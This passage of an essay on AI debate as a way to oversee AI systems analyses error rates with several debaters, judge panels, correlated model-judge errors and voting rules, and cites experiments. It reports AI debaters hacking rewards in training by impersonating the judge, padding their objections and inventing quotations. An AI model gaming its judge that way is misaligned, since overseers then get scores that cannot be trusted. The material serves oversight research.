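Suppose one party is honest and each of the others defends a different false case. Each false case would fool the judge 30% of the time if nobody challenged it. Each rival, honest or not, independently has a 30% chance of exposing it. These numbers are made up for illustration.

With two parties, the one false case survives if it would fool the judge and the honest party fails to expose it, which happens $0.3\times0.7=21\%$ of the time. With $n$ parties there are $n-1$ false cases, and each faces $n-1$ critics. The chance that at least one survives is

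$$1-\left[1-0.3\,(0.7)^{\,n-1}\right]^{n-1}.$$

A third party raises this chance to 27%, because it adds a second false case and the one extra critic doesn't make up for that. The chance peaks at four parties and first drops below its two-party level at seven. With ten parties it falls to 10%, because each false case faces nine critics.

This assumes that the judge changes their mind when someone points out a real flaw. If the judge's error is systematic and rebuttals have no effect, extra critics don't help and only the number of false cases matters. The chance that at least one false case survives is then $1-0.7^{\,n-1}$.

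| Parties | All rivals criticise independently | Each false case has one effective critic | Rebuttals fail |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 21% | 21% | 30% |
| 3 | 27% | 38% | 51% |
| 4 | 28% | 51% | 66% |
| 5 | 26% | 61% | 76% |
| 10 | 10% | 88% | 96% |

The middle column may be the most realistic for AI debaters. If all the parties are copies of one model, they may all miss the same flaw, and nine critics would then be no more useful than one. The same figures apply if the dishonest parties don't criticise one another, as in A and C's alliance, leaving only the honest party to criticise them. A developer who wants the benefit of many critics therefore needs parties that find different flaws and have a reason to report them.

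A false case that survives doesn't always win, because the judge also finds the true case convincing. If rebuttals fail and the judge picks at random among the cases that still seem convincing, the honest party wins 85% of the time with two parties, 63% with four and 32% with ten. A blind choice among ten parties would pick the honest one 10% of the time.

The final column also assumes that each false case exploits a different weakness. If the official trusts any case with a glossy diagram, and every dishonest party uses one, the false cases all succeed or all fail. The chance that at least one survives then stays at 30%, however many there are. Adding parties does the most harm when the judge has many separate weaknesses and each new party tries a different one.

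So far the judge has never wrongly rejected the true case, but critics can also make false objections. Suppose each rival has a 5% chance of persuading the official that B's sound case has a fatal flaw. B's case survives 95% of the time against one rival, 86% against three and 63% against nine. Extra critics therefore help only if the judge can tell a real flaw from an invented one.

### Why the top score is usually too high

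When the official scores every case and picks the highest, random error also inflates the winning score, and the inflation grows with the number of parties. Suppose all the cases deserve 60 points, and the official's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The highest score will then average about 66 with two parties, 70 with four and 75 with ten, because the winner is the case with the largest error in its favor.

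If B's case deserves a score of 70 and every other case deserves 60, the judge ranks B first 76% of the time against one rival, 55% against three and 34% against nine. The judge is as careful as before, but each added rival is another case the judge might score too high and place above B.

The engineers should therefore not read a winning score of 75 as a measure of how likely the diagnosis is to be right. If another judge scored only the winner, without seeing the first score, the new score would not include the part of the excess that is due to chance. It would still be too high if both judges liked glossy diagrams.

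With more than two parties, random error may not average out in training. Suppose four cases all deserve a score of 60, but the official's scores for one of them have a standard deviation of 20, compared with 5 for the others. That case will come first about 42% of the time, although its fair share is 25%. Against a single rival it would win half the time, which is its fair share. Training that rewards first place among four would therefore encourage arguments that divide opinion, much as it encourages the gambles described earlier.

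### Human judges and a second party

Experiments with human judges have mostly compared two debaters with a single adviser, a setup called consultancy. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues (2023) had people argue about a text that the judge couldn't read. Judges were wrong 16% of the time after a debate and 26% of the time after hearing one adviser, who might be defending the wrong answer.

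Khan and colleagues (2024) used AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Debate also helped these human judges, and they became more accurate when the researchers chose more persuasive debaters. That was encouraging, because persuasiveness also helps a debater who is lying.

In both experiments the debaters could quote evidence that the judge could not otherwise see, so part of the benefit may have come from finding the right passage. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the text too. More recently, Carro and colleagues found that, without hidden evidence, debate improved people's judgments but a single adviser did not, though accuracy remained modest.

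These results support adding a second debater. But one of the two debaters was always right, as in the other experiments with two opposing answers, so the results don't show that a third would help.

### Judges who approve too much

Whether a judge tends to approve wrong answers or reject right ones matters more as the number of parties grows. Suppose a judge considers each case separately, approves 10% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. With one honest party among four, the judge has a 10% chance of rejecting the right answer and a 27% chance of approving at least one wrong one. With ten parties, one of them still honest, the first chance stays at 10% but the second rises to 61%.

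*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested how well weaker AI models judge whether a stronger model's solutions to programming problems and visual logic puzzles are correct. Most of the judges tended to approve wrong solutions, and hearing the solver defend its answer made them more inclined to agree with it. The exception was Claude Opus 4.5, which rejected too many correct solutions when judging on its own.

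In three of the five pairings of debaters and judge, adding a critic made the judge approve wrong solutions less often, by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, and the judge rejected right ones about as often as before. The critic made no difference in the other two pairings.

In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections for itself. In one of the failed pairings, the researchers reviewed correct verdicts and found that the judge had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of them when there was no critic. With a critic present, that fell to between 16% and 31%, as the judge began to summarise the disagreement instead of testing it.

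The official might do the same with four conflicting reports. Three critics who each raise a real flaw help little if the official only notes that the experts disagree. A test before the debate could show whether the official's checking stays reliable as the number of parties rises.

Giving the judge two independent advocates on the programming problems did not close the gap in the pairing where debate had helped. This suggests that the benefit came from having a critic look for errors rather than from having more advocates.

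*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a June 2026 update by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, added mathematics problems and concluded that debate helps when the weak judge is above a certain level of ability. All of this work used AI judges and tasks whose answers a computer could check. People may err in other ways, especially on questions such as what caused a crack, where nobody can test the answer by running a program.

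### Training against a weak judge

Those experiments did not train the debaters, but training gives debaters time to find a judge's weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a team at Google DeepMind trained a model to solve mathematics problems and rewarded it when a weaker model judged its solution correct. The judge did not learn during training. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress.

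When the solver was alone, it soon learned to fool the judge. Its reward kept rising while the share of correct solutions fell. About 30% of the way through training, roughly 90% of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

A critic with an opposing reward prevented most of this. The judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the solver's accuracy held steady after reaching its peak. That peak was only slightly higher with a critic (74.7%) than without one (72.6%). Training on the known answers reached 77.3%.

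The critic also exploited the judge in early tests without a word limit. Its objections grew longer and longer, and it won almost every debate because the judge favored length. The researchers solved this with limits of up to 150 words, which left less room to explain a subtle error. They think debaters built on current models will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the designers restrict them in some way.

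The critic was told to confirm correct solutions, but it got more reward for attacking them, and by the end of training it rarely conceded. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic began inventing quotations and claiming that the solver had misread the question. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable, even though the reply was full of capital letters and accusations.

False objections are a serious concern in a debate with four parties. If each of debater B's three rivals may write 150 words against B's case, the judge will read 450 words of criticism. A limit that keeps one rival under control could let three overwhelm the judge. The organisers could split a single 150-word allowance among the rivals, but each would then have only 50 words to explain a flaw.

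One of the team's failed alternatives also suggests a risk in adding candidates. They showed the judge two solutions to the same problem, without a critic, and had it choose the better one. The solver learned to exploit this judge faster than it did a judge that saw only one solution, because the judge comparing two often preferred a solution for reasons unrelated to its correctness. Side-by-side comparison may reduce random mistakes, as some of the earlier tests found, but still leave a weakness that training can exploit.

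### People with three or more advisers

There is very little evidence about how people choose among several advisers who disagree. The closest test may be Deception Chess, a series of games that members of the online forum LessWrong began in 2023. A weak player gets advice from three experts while playing a stronger opponent, but two of the experts secretly want the player to lose. Like the bridge official, the player knows less than the experts and doesn't know which of them to trust.

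A few such games can show how dishonest experts argue and which of their explanations a weaker player finds believable. They can't give an error rate, because the result depends on dozens of moves and the opponent's mistakes as well as the advice. A player may trust the wrong adviser and still win. The player can also learn during the game which advisers gave bad advice, while the official has to choose a repair before seeing how any repair turns out.

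Measuring the effect of a third debater would take far more data. Researchers would need to give the same questions to comparable judges, some hearing two debaters and others three, with one honest debater in every debate. If the true error rates were 21% and 27%, as in the illustration with independent critics, researchers would need about 800 verdicts in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If rebuttals failed and the rates were 30% and 51%, about 80 verdicts in each group would be enough.

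## Using several judges

One judge may overlook the date on a photograph, but five judges probably won't all overlook it. A panel can correct a mistake that only one judge makes, but not one that most of its members share. In that case, the vote may make a wrong answer look well supported.

### When a majority beats one judge

In 1785, the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet showed that as a panel of judges grows, the chance that its majority is right rises toward certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Jury Theorems* explains that this holds when the judges choose between two options by majority vote and are competent and independent. Competent judges are right more than half the time. Judges are independent if a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by another more likely.

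How much a larger panel helps depends on how accurate each judge is. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, calculate that if each judge is right 60% of the time, a panel of 11 is right 75% of the time and a panel of 101 is right 98% of the time. If each judge is right only 51% of the time, a panel of 1,001 is right 74% of the time. The people who judged AI debates for Carro and colleagues were right 57.6% of the time. A panel of three independent judges with that accuracy would be right 61% of the time, and a panel of seven would be right 66% of the time.

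The theorem also implies that a panel does worse than a single judge when an argument would fool most judges. A lie that fools 60% of officials fools the majority of a seven-member panel 71% of the time, while one that fools 40% of officials fools the majority only 29% of the time. Debaters trained with a panel as the judge would therefore learn to drop arguments that mislead only a minority of people and to look for ones that mislead most.

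### Four answers instead of two

Condorcet's condition is hard to meet when four parties argue, because an official who names the right cause 40% of the time does much better than chance but is still usually wrong. List and Goodin prove that 40% can be enough. If each judge independently names the right answer more often than any other single answer, the right answer is the most likely to get the most votes, and its chance of doing so approaches certainty as the panel grows.

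In the bridge example, suppose each official names the bearing 40% of the time, the weld 30%, the pier 20% and the lorries 10%. List and Goodin's figures for this case give the bearing an outright win 51% of the time with 11 officials, 77% with 51 and 98% with 301. Small panels gain much less because their votes often split. Three officials would pick the bearing 44% of the time if a random draw settled ties, barely more than the 40% for one official alone.

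For a panel of judges, the right answer's lead over the most popular wrong answer matters more than each judge's accuracy. In one example with five options, each judge is right only 35% of the time, but no wrong answer is chosen more than 20% of the time. A panel of 51 such judges is right 88% of the time. If each judge is instead right 40% of the time but chooses one particular wrong answer 35% of the time, a panel of the same size is right only 61% of the time.

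A duplicate party that splits the bearing's votes can therefore do more harm in a larger panel. If B and E get 20% each and the weld keeps 30%, every extra official makes the weld more likely to win. The organisers can avoid this by counting votes for causes instead of parties, if they can tell when two parties are defending the same cause.

### How shared mistakes undo the theorem

Independence is the condition that real panels are least likely to meet. The error correlation $r$ measures how dependent the judges' errors are. It is 0 if one judge's mistakes give no information about another's, and 1 if the judges always make mistakes together.

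Suppose $K$ judges each have error rate $e$, and every pair has the same correlation. The share of the panel that errs varies from question to question. Its variance, the usual measure of that spread, is

$$\frac{e(1-e)\,[1+(K-1)r]}{K}.$$

A single judge's error has variance $e(1-e)$, and each ordered pair of different judges adds $r$ times as much. The formula sums these terms over $K$ judges and $K(K-1)$ ordered pairs, then divides by $K^2$ to get the variance of the average.

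With an error rate of 0.3, one judge has a variance of 0.21. Using seven independent judges reduces it to 0.03, but if the correlation between judges is 0.9, it falls only to 0.19. If seven judges give identical answers on 90% of questions and vote independently on the rest, their correlation is 0.9 and the majority is right 72% of the time, compared with 70% for one judge and 87% for seven independent judges.

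Dividing one judge's variance by the panel's gives the number of independent judges that would reduce the variance equally:

$$K_{\text{eff}}=\frac{K}{1+(K-1)r}.$$

For the seven highly correlated judges, this number is 1.1. It can't exceed $1/r$ however many judges join, so a panel with a correlation of 0.5 is never worth more than two independent judges. The number only compares variances and doesn't predict how often the majority will be right.

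Judges can make correlated mistakes even if they never meet. Suppose each judge is right 80% of the time on two-thirds of questions and 20% of the time on the other third, where the false case is especially persuasive. Each judge is then right 60% of the time overall. Their mistakes are independent on any one question, but the correlation across all questions is 0.33 because they tend to fail on the same hard ones. A majority vote of seven judges would be right 66% of the time, and no panel could get above 67%, because a larger panel is more likely to choose the wrong answer on the hard questions. Debaters skilled at judge hacking would make such questions more common.

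### How alike model judges are

Several teams measured these correlations in 2026, all among AI models that judge written answers or label text. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested judges that chose the better of two responses. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports figures for a panel that checked labels for online shopping. Yang and colleagues also asked the same model for its verdict several times, as developers might do to avoid finding different judges.

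| Panel | Judges or votes | Error correlation | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Open-weight judges (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Models from seven families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Shopping-label panel (*SynthAVE*) | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| One MiniMax model, asked five times (Yang and colleagues) | 5 | 0.66–0.71 | 1.3–1.4 |
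| One Qwen3 model, asked five times (Yang and colleagues) | 5 | 0.94–0.97 | 1.0 |

Asking one model repeatedly barely improves accuracy. On a set of deliberately tricky comparisons, Qwen3-1.7B was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five.

Different models do only slightly better. If Kohli's nine judges had made independent mistakes, their majority should have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. All nine were wrong together on 51 of the 1,000 questions, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their mistakes were independent. Even unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time. An official who treated nine agreeing models as nine separate opinions would badly overestimate how reliable their verdict was.

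Accurate judges can still make the same mistakes. The three frontier models in Hossain and colleagues' test were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as expected by chance. Errors were about as correlated between models from different companies as between models from the same one. A frontier model and an open-weight one shared far fewer errors, with a correlation of only 0.07. A mixed panel of eleven models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models. Adding independent judges can therefore lower accuracy if they are much weaker than the existing ones.

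A different design doesn't guarantee different mistakes either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary language models with Jev, which gives probabilities without writing out any reasoning. On the errors Jev made most confidently, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated its wrong answer. If their errors had been independent of Jev's, 50.3% would have done so.

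A low average correlation can also hide a weakness that most judges share. Suppose four of seven officials trust any case with a glossy diagram, and the other three don't. A liar with a diagram wins every vote. Only 6 of the 21 pairs share the weakness, so if the other pairs err independently, the average correlation is at most 0.29. Hossain and colleagues found that when they concentrated errors in a smaller group of judges, the measured correlation could fall while majority decisions became less reliable.

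Giving some judges more weight helps little. Kohli tried weighting each judge by its accuracy, and also tried a standard method that estimates accuracy from the votes. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel's performance and that of an ideal panel of independent judges. The votes contained too little separate information for any formula to close much of the gap.

People may be more independent than models. Kohli estimated that ten people labelling the same sentences would be equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, about twice the figure for the nine models. The estimate treats the people as interchangeable, and they read single sentences with nobody trying to persuade them. Judges in a debate all hear the same arguments, which could make their errors more alike. Varying the speaking order from judge to judge would reduce one shared source of error.

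### People who vote after a debate

Carro and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on panels that judge AI debates. They analysed 507 human judgments on ten scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft, quantum computers and images of black holes. Each topic had ten narrower questions, each with one true statement and one false one. On supersonic aircraft, for example, people had to decide whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research and then lost interest.

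The participants were not experts, and the researchers told them not to look anything up. About half were selected to begin with a false belief about the general topic. Each person chose one of two statements, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, read a debate and then chose again. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, each defending one statement in three turns of at most 100 words. In a separate condition, a single AI adviser defended one statement, which could be true or false, while the participant asked it questions.

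People who began with the false belief gained most from the debate. Their accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, though most still ended up wrong. The single adviser left accuracy almost unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after, but raised average confidence from 57 to 73.

To study voting, Carro and colleagues sorted 216 judgments into 72 groups of three, each from people who had read the same debate. They counted each group's votes before and after the debate, first equally and then with more weight for confident judges. In two other conditions, people discussed the question after reading the debate and giving their own answers. In one, small groups talked for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. In the other, one person talked with two AI models, each arguing for one of the statements.

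| Procedure | Before the debate | After the debate | After discussion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One judge | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Majority vote of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Confidence-weighted vote of three | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |
| Discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

The last two rows count individual answers instead of group verdicts. The improvements in the first three rows were statistically significant, and those in the last two were not.

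Most of the 19-point gain comes from the debate rather than from voting, because it compares a group's vote before the debate with its vote after. Across the three experiments that supplied the groups, individual judges were right about 59% of the time after reading the debate. A majority vote of three independent judges with that accuracy would be right 63% of the time, which is almost exactly what the groups achieved. There is therefore no sign that shared mistakes cancelled the benefit of voting, but with 72 groups, the groups' accuracy could easily be ten points too high or too low.

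The evidence for weighting votes by confidence is even weaker. After the debate, the weighted vote was right in 47 groups and the plain vote in 45. Confidence was informative, since judgments with a confidence of at least 75 were right 74% of the time. But the single adviser raised confidence without raising accuracy, so a trained debater might learn to make the judges who favor it feel certain so that their votes count for more.

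### Why discussion adds so little

Talking to one another did not make the human judges more accurate. In the human-only groups, accuracy fell from 63.0% to 62.2% while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. People who changed their minds were about as likely to switch away from the right answer as to switch to it.

The results for model judges were weaker throughout. Among models with no assigned belief, the debate improved GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues built panels by instructing some judges to hold the true general belief and others the false one, with one side larger by one judge. Panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 improved from 50.5% to 53.8% under majority voting and from 52.5% to 55.3% under weighted voting, but neither gain was significant. Panels of seven were not reliably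 better than panels of three.

The averages don't show how much the panel's vote depended on what most of its members believed at the start. When two of the three copies began with the false belief, the vote was right 12.1% of the time both before and after the debate. When two began with the true belief, it was right 88.9% of the time before the debate and 95.5% after.

Discussion then pulled judges towards the majority. Copies of Claude Sonnet 4 in the minority changed their answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for those in the majority. When the researchers required the panel to agree, 53.8% of the minority gave way, and the group's accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. The pull didn't favor the truth, since in the three-judge panels of copies, minority judges who began with the true belief gave up a right answer 25.8% of the time, while those who began with the false belief adopted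 the right answer 17.7% of the time.

In panels drawn from several models, by contrast, discussion brought more minority judges over to the right answer than away from it, and seven-judge panels improved from 58.3% to 64.3%. Carro and colleagues also gave these judges different personal backgrounds, so it isn't clear whether the mix of models or the mix of backgrounds helped. They didn't test voting with these panels.

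*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) reports similar results for small models that checked AI-written solutions against reference answers. Majority votes among three good judges added 0.06 percentage points to the best judge's 89.55% accuracy, and discussion lowered accuracy in every configuration tested. These judges already had the right answer, so they had little to learn from one another.

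In the bridge example, this is a reason to have the officials record their votes before they talk. Discussion may still help them find out why they disagree, especially if one of them has noticed something in the photograph that the others missed. If they voted again afterwards, the organisers could compare the two sets of votes and see whether the discussion had produced a new argument or only a larger majority.

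Carro and colleagues tested only two-party debates, so their experiment can't show how a panel would vote among four causes. The debaters had no training against these judges. The questions were fairly simple, and no outside experts checked the statements. Carro and colleagues call their panel results preliminary.

### Counting judges first or matches first

With four debaters, the organisers also have to decide when to count the judges' votes. They can take a majority in each match and then find a winner from the match results, or they can let each judge name an overall winner and count those choices. The two methods are identical with two debaters, but with four they can pick different winners. Suppose five judges rank the debaters like this, from most to least convincing.

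| Official | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (weld) | B (bearing) | C (pier) | D (lorries) |
| 2 | A | B | D | C |
| 3 | B | A | C | D |
| 4 | C | B | D | A |
| 5 | D | B | C | A |

If each official names a winner, A gets two votes and the others get one each, so the engineers repair the weld. If the officials vote on each pair of debaters, B beats A 3–2 and beats both C and D 4–1, so the engineers repair the bearing.

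A different set of rankings has the opposite effect. Suppose two officials put B first. The other three misread the photograph and put B last, and one of them puts A first, another C and the third D. B now gets the most first choices, two out of five, but loses every match 3–2.

The better method depends on how the judges go wrong. Counting votes within each match works better when most judges prefer the honest case to any given rival, even if each judge often prefers some rival to it. Counting votes for the overall winner works better when each judge either fully grasps the honest case or dismisses it altogether. The theory of debate gives more reason to count within matches, because its central claim is that an honest debater can beat any single liar.

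When judges' errors are random, a knockout also works better if the majority decides each match than if each judge runs a separate knockout. In the earlier contest among eight parties, with judges who are right 80% of the time, deciding each match by the majority of three verdicts gave the honest party a 72% chance of winning. Suppose instead that three judges each run a knockout with its own random draw and find all liars equally persuasive. The party named by the most judges wins, and ties are settled at random. This also takes 21 hearings, but the honest party's chance falls to 62%. When the majority decides each match, the other two judges can correct a mistake before it eliminates anyone. In a separate knockout, a single mistake can eliminate the honest party, and the rest of that judge's hearings are then wasted.

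The gap shrinks as the panel grows. With five judges, the figures are 84% and 78%. List and Goodin compared the most-votes rule with others, including pairwise ones, and found it almost as accurate once there were more than about 50 voters. Few organisers could afford 50 human judges for one debate, so the choice of rule still matters for a panel of three or five.

Voting within matches also has a practical advantage, because each match can have a new panel and no official has to hear all six. Its main drawback is that the majorities can form a cycle, as in the Condorcet paradox. If the same five officials hear every match, their 30 verdicts are enough to apply both methods, provided each official's own verdicts produce a clear winner. If the two results differ, the engineers will know, without extra hearings, that the choice of repair depends on the counting method.
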